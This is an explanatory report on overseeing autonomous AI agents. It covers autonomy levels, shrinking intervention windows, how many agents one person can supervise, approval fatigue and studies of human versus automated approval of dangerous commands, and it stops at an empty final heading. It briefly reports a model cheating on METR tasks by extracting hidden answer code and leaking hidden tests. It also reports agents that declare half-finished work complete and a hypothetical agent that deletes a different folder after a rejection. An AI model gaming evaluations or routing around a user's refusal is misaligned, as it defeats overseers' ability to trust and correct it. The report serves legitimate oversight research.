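# Scalable oversight of highly autonomous AI agents: how the chance to intervene shrinks and what can take its place

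## Levels of autonomy and what each leaves for the user to do

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions in pursuit of a goal. A chatbot answers with text and leaves the user to decide what to do with it, whereas an agent can itself run code, edit files, send messages or fill in web forms. Oversight of agents is how people check, correct and stop this work. It depends on whether the overseer can judge the work well enough, and can do so before an action becomes irreversible. Both become harder as agents work for longer without contacting anyone.

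### How an agent works

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find out why a website's login page fails. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, reads the request and produces a first instruction, such as to open a file. Ordinary software around the model carries it out and returns the result. The model reads the result, chooses the next step and continues until the task appears finished. Each action, such as a command, a file edit or a web request, is a tool call. The full record of the agent's steps on a task is its trajectory.

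What an agent can damage depends largely on its tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes tools that only read information from tools that can also change it. It also separates tools that reach an organisation's own systems or outside services from tools that work only inside a sandbox. A sandbox is an enclosed computing environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) points out that someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability. The material an agent reads also creates risk, because instructions hidden in a web page or document can divert the agent from its user's task. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

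### Five roles for the user

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later example. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists three possible bases for grading AI agents: the agent's task performance, the agent's role and the user's role.

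*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a commonly referenced scale of five levels, each named for the role left to the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever issues the initial request, and may be another AI agent.

| Level | User's role | Controls the design must include | Example systems, June 2025 |
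|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | User manages the planning; agent acts only when called on or after approval | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent can hand work to each other; both see the progress | OpenAI Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond simple approvals | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| 4 | Approver | Agent asks before consequential actions; user can set the conditions for asking | Manus, Devin |
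| 5 | Observer | Emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

(OpenAI's product called Operator sits at level 2, despite its name.)

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same request, in which a user asks how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents. At level 1, the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked. At level 2, the user and the agent divide the plan between them. The user can rewrite the agent's text or take over its work at any moment, for instance after noticing references that do not exist.

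At level 3 the agent leads. It drafts a plan for a broad literature review, then research questions, then data analysis, and the user comments on it. If the user wants to review the research questions before any data analysis, the agent removes the analysis from the plan. During the work it asks the user which areas of the literature deserve more depth and asks for feedback on its references. The user can comment on the draft, pause the agent and have it redo earlier steps. However, the user may no longer be able to take over the work or edit the output freely, and instead asks the agent to make corrections.

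At Level 4, the agent no longer consults the user. Before the task starts, the user can list actions that need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent still displays its plan, but only for information. It chooses sources and datasets itself and ignores articles it cannot open. In the example, it contacts the user about login details for certain websites, an access key for an analysis tool, and the format of the final report. For the format, it proposes a casual document in bullet points, which the user confirms or rejects.

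At level 5, the agent no longer asks the user even these questions. The user submits the request and receives a finished report with code and figures. When the agent meets an obstacle, it keeps trying or works around it. The user can read activity logs but cannot add information, correct the plan or reject an individual step. The off switch stops everything the agent is doing.

The approver has less control in this example than the name suggests. None of the agent's three questions has much to do with whether the report will be correct. A poor dataset would harm its conclusions more than a poor format, but the agent asks about datasets only if the user listed that choice in advance. An observer who notices the poor dataset in the logs can only let the work continue or stop it.

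An approver also depends on the agent or an automated check to escalate decisions to them. If an agent fails to recognise that an action is consequential, the approver isn't asked about it. Feng and colleagues leave open how to make agents recognise such actions reliably. They consider level 4 suitable for tasks with many low-stakes decisions, but write that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. The exceptions are closed environments, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world, and material so complex that a user's involvement would introduce errors.

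### Autonomy as a design choice

The model, the tools and the computer stay the same in all five versions of the example. This supports Feng and colleagues' main argument, that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, while a much weaker agent can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. If they are right, a developer or an outside body can cap autonomy without limiting capability, and they propose certificates for this purpose.

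They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which for an AI agent depends on its tools. An agent that runs all day in the background but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the autonomy design determines whether a person must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself. For example, requiring approval for a bank transfer does not make the transfer reversible.

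*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies a similar idea inside organisations. Each of its five levels of allowed autonomy, from "hands on" to "mind off", represents how much accountability an organisation will accept for an application. The paper predicts that most real applications will stay within the lowest three levels.

However, measuring autonomy does not fully separate it from capability. Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent alone at first, then adding user involvement each round until it passes a success threshold. The agent's level is the least involvement it needs to pass. An agent could be rated level 3 because its developer designed it to ask for advice, or because it cannot finish the task without help. A regulator would need to know which, since a better model would remove only the second reason.

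### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents often use older terms, familiar from the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon acts without any human input. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) defines the terms more generally as direct human involvement in a process, human oversight of an otherwise automated process, and no human at all.

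These terms fit agents reasonably well. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, classes explicit approval of each action as "in the loop". It reserves "out of the loop" for full autonomy, where people learn of an action afterwards or never. By these definitions, an approver is in the loop for the actions that trigger a question and at best on the loop for the rest. The Australian Government's standard for agentic AI offers its agencies the on-the-loop model as one way to keep oversight. In this model, systems run autonomously while people observe and intervene when needed. That requires more than level 5 provides, unless switching the agent off counts as sufficient intervention.

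Having a person on the loop does not guarantee much supervision. Human Rights Watch classed some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop. It quoted the military writer Peter W. Singer, who said that operators of the C-RAM, a US system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, have half a second to override it and that few are willing to. A user who never opens an agent's activity logs is also effectively out of the loop.

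### Scalable oversight

According to IMDA, continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep supervision reliable when AI work is too hard, too long or too plentiful for people to check directly. The term goes back to 2016, when Dario Amodei and colleagues used it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for the problem of training a system to respect goals that are too difficult to check often. Their example was a cleaning robot that should treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, although it can only rarely ask people what they have lost. Later research has mostly studied how AI can help human judges.

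People overseeing agents also face a deadline, because a correct judgment about an email is of limited use once the agent has sent it. The intervention window is the time between the first visible sign of a harmful action and the moment when nobody can prevent or undo it.

### Where products stood at the end of 2025

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, including how much control each product left to its users. They started with 95 candidates and kept those that reached at least level 2, could reliably make three or more tool calls on their own, and could change things on a computer. Each product also had to be publicly available and general-purpose, which excluded coding-only tools and systems that AI companies run internally.

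The researchers filled in 45 fields per agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations. They did not test the agents' behaviour, and the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments on the drafts. The levels below are therefore based mainly on what companies disclose.

| Type of agent | Number | Typical level | Main opportunity for the user to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 1–3 | Between turns of the conversation |
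| Browser | 5 | 4–5 | At high-risk steps, in some products |
| Enterprise | 13 | 1–2 while being built, often 3–5 in operation | During configuration |

Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT worked in turns, carrying out one set of actions and then waiting for the next message. But the autonomy of chat agents varies even within a single product, where ordinary chat counts as level 1 and a "deep research" mode can reach levels 3 to 5. ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also belong to the chat category, and both reached level 4. Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not anticipate when a request in a chat window will trigger consequential actions elsewhere.

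Browser agents operate web pages by clicking, typing and navigating. In two of them, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, users could not easily intervene or steer after sending the request until the task ended. Being able to intervene is especially important here because browser agents constantly read pages written by strangers, and researchers documented prompt injection weaknesses in two of the five agents.

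On enterprise platforms, a business user typically sets an agent's triggers, permitted actions and limits by hand. Once deployed, the agent may start work whenever an email arrives or a database entry changes. Staufer and colleagues name six platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and n8n, whose agents often run this way with no human involvement during the task. In those cases, the user makes every decision before anyone has seen the email or database change that triggers the agent. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval of actions by default, but automatically triggered agents can run without it.

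Agents asked for approval before actions considered risky. Three developer agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as file edits and commands. Four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five of the 30 agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Opera Neon, offered a live "watch mode" for critical actions. These counts do not measure how often agents on enterprise platforms ask for approval, which depends on how each customer configures them.

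The agents also varied in how much of their activity they showed. Ten provided detailed action traces together with the model's written reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without detailed traces of tool calls. For many enterprise agents, public information did not reveal whether anyone could monitor an individual run. Although 20 of the 30 agents documented some way to pause or stop them, an observer has little besides this information for deciding when to do so. Public safety evidence does not make up for this. The AI Agent Index website lists 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

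In June 2026 the website still carried the 2025 edition, and at least one major product has changed since the cutoff. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and it links frequent prompting to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to what they are approving. In March 2026 the company described an "auto mode" in which separate automated checks, called classifiers, take over permission decisions. It has since made this mode the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

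Staufer and colleagues graded Claude Code at levels 1 to 4, with level 4 only for users who switched on automatic approval. Automatic permission decisions are now the default for subscribers on the three plans, so the Index's description of a developer agent that stops to ask before each sensitive operation is out of date for them.

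## Why the time to intervene shrinks

Someone who wants to prevent harm from an agent has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and stop the agent, all within the intervention window. The condition for a successful intervention is therefore:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to stop < intervention window*

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records from a database. The agent misreads the instructions and starts deleting the records of real customers. Deleted records go to a recycle bin, which the agent empties 20 steps after the first wrong deletion. At 90 seconds per step, the user has 30 minutes to intervene. If the user checks the log every 10 minutes, takes 5 minutes to understand the problem and takes 1 minute to stop the agent, the agent will stop within 16 minutes of the first wrong deletion.

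Each later row of the table changes one thing about this case. The times are illustrative and given in minutes. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task.

| Case | Notice (at most) | Understand | Stop | Total | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: one agent, a look every 10 minutes | 10 | 5 | 1 | 16 | 30 |
| Speed: each step takes 3 seconds | 10 | 5 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
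| Task length: the task lasts all day and the user looks once an hour | 60 | 5 | 1 | 66 | 30 |
| Parallel agents: the user looks at four agents in turn, one every 10 minutes | 40 | 5 | 1 | 46 | 30 |
| Delegation: a subagent does the deleting, and the user has to find and stop it separately | 10 | 5 | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Opaque work: the log contains only a vague summary | 10 | 25 | 1 | 36 | 30 |
| Irreversible action: there is no recycle bin | 10 | 5 | 1 | 16 | 0 |

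Only the user in the starting case intervenes in time. Some of the others could do so by paying more attention. For example, the user with the day-long task could look every 20 minutes. But if the first wrong deletion can't be undone, someone or something has to block it before it happens. An approval prompt can do this because the agent waits for the answer, although frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue.

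One cause can also change several terms at once. A vague summary takes longer to interpret, and if it leaves out the first deletions, the first visible sign comes later, which shortens the window.

The second International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, raised the same concern in February 2026. According to a summary on Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, the experts warned that agents could compound the reliability problems of current AI. The agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before failures cause harm. Bengio said at a summit in India that "having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight," as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. If autonomy means operating without the user's involvement, this is true almost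 by definition. Other safeguards may make up for the lost involvement, but they also have to work before failures cause harm.

### Speed, task length and opaque work

If an agent acts every 3 seconds and a user checks on it every 10 minutes, it takes 200 steps between checks. If a mistake is equally likely at any of those steps, the agent takes another 100 steps on average before the user checks again. Reading the 200 log entries at 3 seconds each then takes the user 10 minutes, during which the agent adds another 200.

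Longer tasks also give an agent more opportunities to make a mistake. If the chance of a serious error is *p* at each step, the chance of completing *n* steps without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 0.1% chance per step, an agent gets through 200 steps without a serious error 82% of the time, but through 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. To get through 1,000 steps 99% of the time, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step.

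These figures assume that every step carries the same risk, whatever happened before. Real agents can correct some of their own mistakes, which makes the formula overstate the risk, but an early mistake can also spoil later steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes agents that lose track of an earlier decision, drift away from the goal or declare a half-finished job complete.

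The survey also found that checking only the final result becomes less informative as tasks get longer. An overseer who sees only the result cannot tell which of 1,000 steps caused a failure, or whether an agent that succeeded did something harmful along the way. Researchers have responded by evaluating individual steps, which is more informative but gives a human overseer more to read.

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. An overseer who looked only at the final score would have counted such runs as successes.

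### How many agents one person can supervise

Research on robots offers a formula for how many machines one person can control at once. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) calls this number the fan-out (FO) and estimates it as:

*FO = AT / IT*

Activity time (AT) is the average time a robot makes effective progress after an instruction. Interaction time (IT) is how long the user has to spend on each robot. A driver steers a car almost constantly, so the two times are nearly equal and one person can drive only one car. A factory robot may run for months after a day of setup, so its fan-out is very high.

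Olsen and Wood first tried to use neglect time, how long a robot can run while its user ignores it. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* had used this to measure a robot's autonomy. Olsen and Wood gave simulated robots random starting points and goals, and timed them until they arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than the times people actually left the robots alone. Users redirected the robots early when they saw dead ends coming, and set shorter goals because they did not trust the robots to solve small problems. Activity time was easier to measure and fitted the formula better.

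The formula is less simple than it looks, because interaction time itself depends on the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into at least four parts:

- checking all the robots and choosing which one needs attention
- recalling that robot's goal and situation
- working out what it should do
- giving the command

The first part takes longer with more robots, and the second takes longer when their situations differ more. Adding robots therefore improves results only up to a plateau. Beyond it, extra robots may make results worse, because they still need attention.

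The same formula gives a rough estimate for AI agents. Suppose a coding agent works for 10 minutes after each instruction and then needs 2 minutes of its user's time, which gives a fan-out of 5. With a better model that can work for 45 minutes, the fan-out rises to 22 if 2 minutes of the user's time is still enough. But 45 minutes of work usually takes longer to review than 10. If the interaction time rises to 9 minutes, the user can again manage only five agents.

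Even this estimate is too generous for oversight, because it concerns how many agents a person can keep busy. Olsen and Wood's simulated robots stopped when they hit an obstacle, so it was obvious which ones needed help. Olsen and Wood acknowledged that progress is harder to judge in more intelligent robots. For example, a person can't tell from an agent's activity level whether it is deleting the right customer records.

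The intervention condition separately limits how many agents a user can oversee. In the database example, the window is 30 minutes and the user needs 6 minutes to understand the problem and stop the agent. That leaves 24 minutes to get back to each agent, enough for about 12 agents at 2 minutes per visit. So a user with 22 agents could keep all of them busy and still arrive too late. If the agents act every 3 seconds, the window is 1 minute, and the user cannot reliably protect against this mistake even with a single agent.

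How long users leave an agent alone also depends on what they believe about it. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the time a robot can operate by itself from the time its user thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, but the number a person achieves also depends on the user's belief. In the study, the two most common earlier models overestimated fan-out. Someone supervising AI agents will waste attention if they underestimate this time and check too late if they overestimate it.

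OpenAI's researchers already use coding agents throughout the day, often in concurrent sessions, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes a further stage, in which an orchestrator turns a backlog of tasks into continuous work for other agents and a person steps in only when something fails. Osmani calls this "management by exception". Ten subagents that each act every 3 seconds take 2,000 steps in 10 minutes. Management by exception works only if failures among those steps become visible in time for the person to intervene.

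### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides data from late 2025 and early 2026 on how much freedom people give agents in everyday use. For Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions. It also analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API, the service through which other companies build Claude into their own products, but could not link those calls into sessions. Claude classified the data because privacy constraints prevented the researchers from inspecting it themselves.

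A turn in Claude Code begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

| Measure | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Longest Claude Code turns (99.9th percentile) | Rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026 | Declined somewhat after mid-January |
| Median Claude Code turn | About 45 seconds, with little change | Many new users joined, who tend to give the agent less freedom |
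| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions | The default setting required manual approval |
| Turns that users interrupted | 5% at around 10 sessions, about 9% among experienced users | Experienced users may attempt harder tasks |
| API tool calls with human involvement | 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones | Upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected involvement where there was none |
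| API tool calls that appeared irreversible | 0.8% | Anthropic could not see how actions combined over time |

Most turns were short, but at the January peak one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The longest turns lengthened steadily rather than jumping with each new model. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users' trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements may also have contributed. But turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. Faster models and subagents fit more work into the same time, so the number of steps per turn could have increased even if the median length stayed stable.

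Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions as a change in how people oversee the agent. In its view, beginners approve each action, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. It also concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

The data partly support this interpretation. Users have to pay some attention to interrupt an agent, so not all experienced users have stopped watching. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Stepping in less often did not lead to worse results there, at least as Claude judged them.

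However, interruptions could rise even if users paid less attention. A user who must approve each action can correct the agent by rejecting one. With full auto-approval, the main way to correct it during a turn is to interrupt. Anthropic also acknowledges that harder tasks need more human input, and that the default setting steered beginners towards approving each action.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted Claude to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% users had received enough help, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but we cannot tell from these categories how many did, or how many harmful actions users missed.

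The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The comparison included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. They may have supervised agents differently from the start. The study shows that experienced users still intervene, but it does not show that they catch errors in time, or as reliably as users who approve each action.

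The API data fit the intervention condition better. Anthropic suggests that humans are less involved in complex tasks because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It adds that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, but it could not measure how experienced API users were.

Only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, but agents take a very large number of actions. At that rate, an agent would take an average of 1.6 irreversible actions in the 200 steps between two checks. Many agents never do anything irreversible, while one that answers customers' emails does so with every reply. Nearly half of the API calls came from software engineering, where people can usually test and review work before releasing it, so the share could be higher in other fields.

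### How long a task agents can complete

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. METR pays experts to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. Agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates their success to the experts' times.

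When an agent with a five-hour horizon succeeds at a task that takes people five hours, it typically finishes several times faster than they do. Anthropic compared METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with the longest Claude Code turns, about 42 minutes, and saw signs that users give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. But it warned that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR measures the difficulty of tasks that agents do without human interaction or real consequences, whereas turn length is elapsed time in real use.

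On 20 November 2026, METR updated its measurements of the length of task that AI models can complete (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). It added much longer tasks because the previous set had become too easy to give reliable figures above 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

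The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Equal increases on METR's scale also differ in difficulty. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

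Agents do worse when success is harder to check. In one of METR's new tests, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models still scored better than those of a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

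OpenAI's own data also show that its agents perform unevenly across tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

The gap is wider at higher success rates. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares real use inside AI companies with horizons projected from a general index of AI capability. For the strongest models on 1 September, the projected horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes. Naam's projections are not METR's measurements, so the ratio does not directly test METR's method. But if the internal data are representative, agents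 will probably fail on many real tasks far shorter than the headline horizons.

Even an 80% success rate is low for work that nobody supervises. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones. A successful run can also include a harmful action, since METR scores whether the agent completed the task.

Longer horizons also increase the time needed to understand an agent's work. Suppose a task would take a person 40 hours and an agent works five times as fast. The agent finishes in 8 hours and, at 3 seconds per step, takes 9,600 steps. A reviewer who needs one hour to check five hours of human work would also need 8 hours, so a single agent could occupy a reviewer full time. If the review starts only after the agent finishes, a mistake from the first hour will be at least seven hours old before anyone looks for it.

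## What human approval catches and misses

An approval prompt gives a person time to intervene, but it prevents harm only if the approver recognises a harmful action.

### What an approver has to judge

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user looks at the proposed action and allows or rejects it.

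*Shall We Approve?* (2026) illustrates why approving an agent's commands can be difficult. A user asks an agent to delete the files left over from building a program and then rebuild it. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which many programmers would type themselves. The command is harmless in one workspace but does damage in another, because its effects depend on files that the text of the command doesn't reveal. According to the paper, an approver has to work out what the command will do in the current workspace and whether that falls within the user's request.

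Users usually know best what they asked for, but they often know much less about what the command they are asked to approve will do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants understood agents mainly through what they could observe, such as outputs, file changes and logs. They were less sure how the agents made decisions and used data. When an agent made a request, they considered its scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where the agent was running. Trust and time pressure also affected how closely they looked.

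If the user says yes, the command runs. The user can often also tell the agent not to ask again about similar commands. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone who repeatedly approves an action may be tired of being asked, so designers shouldn't treat these approvals as evidence of a lasting preference.

If the user says no, the agent can try another way to reach the same goal. Suppose it requests permission to delete a folder to free up disk space. The user may object to losing that folder or to deleting anything at all, and a plain "no" could mean either. An agent that acts on the first meaning may delete a different folder. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out an entire approach.

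### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often approvers stop a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

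The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
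| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the human or auto mode could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Auto mode alone stopped 89.0%, so adding the human would have raised detection by about 0.6 percentage points.

Even a weak second check can be useful if it catches what the first one misses. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They stopped only 6, which suggests that the commands auto mode missed were also harder for people to recognise.

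Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue is a plausible explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who clicked through quickly may have reached 50 prompts sooner and been less careful from the start. Fatigue within the session also cannot explain most of the misses, since testers who saw the command early still approved it about 83% of the time.

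The experiment has several limitations:

- **Low stakes:** The testers had no codebase or customers of their own to lose. People may look more closely at commands that could damage their own work. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.
- **Commercial interest:** Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. Its article does not list the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was.
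- **No false alarms:** The detection rates cover only dangerous commands. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so a full comparison also needs the share of harmless commands that each side blocks.

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. The software developer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that constantly asking people to confirm actions does not make them safe, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

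The closest independent evidence is more favourable to human approvers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software as they supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

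Several differences could explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third should have been refused, whereas Anthropic's testers could see dozens of ordinary prompts before the dangerous one. The two studies also used different kinds of actions. Some of Yan's looked helpful, and 88% of these participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

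Human approval can therefore catch most unwanted actions when problems are common and people can understand the prompts. But even then, 40% of the unwanted actions went through.

### Where users say no

Anthropic reported in August that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use, compared with the 93% it had reported in March. This does not prove that people are careless, because if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, someone who rejected every dangerous prompt and nothing else would still approve 99.9%. The planted commands are much better evidence of how carefully people review prompts, because the correct answer was known.

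Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, a far higher rate than for individual commands. Many of these rejections probably concern preferences, such as wanting a different design, rather than danger. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with plans. A plan to move customer records to a new database is easy to compare with what the user wanted, even if the user could not interpret the commands involved.

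Many users have also stopped the prompts from appearing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. Anthropic does not make clear whether these two figures are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. At some point, 62% had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

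Even people who review an agent's code carefully may pay little attention to its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Code review can miss harmful actions because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

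The survey also gives little reason to expect that warnings will help. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to examine their requests less. These findings are self-reported and don't establish causation.

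If people judge plans better than commands, it makes sense to ask them to approve the plan first. But some individual actions still need a check, because a plan cannot cover what happens later. For example, an agent may read a web page containing a prompt injection halfway through the task, and its next action may have nothing to do with the approved plan.

The obvious actions to ask a person about are those that nobody can undo. At the 0.8% rate in Anthropic's usage data, an agent that reliably recognised them would ask about 8 times in a 1,000-step task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review and the flagging of irreversible actions among the alternatives to approving every step. It also describes a feature of Amazon's Bedrock Agents that hands control back to a person, who can change the details of an action or add missing context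 before it runs. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a live service depends on.

Asking less often can be safer, according to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models a reviewer whose attention declines with every request. Anthropic's detection rates can illustrate this. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, four of them dangerous. A system that asks about all 200 will stop 0.2 dangerous actions on average if they all come after the 50th prompt, when people catch 5%. A system that asks about only ten, including three of the dangerous ones, will stop about 0.5 on average if people catch 17%, even though it never asks about the fourth.

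Fewer prompts do not guarantee more careful answers. In a second group of Yan's study, an AI model first cleared eight harmless actions, so participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18. They blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than the group that saw every prompt. Fewer prompts may not have helped because the session was too short to tire participants much, but in that case the remaining errors must have had other causes.

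### Why approvers miss harmful actions

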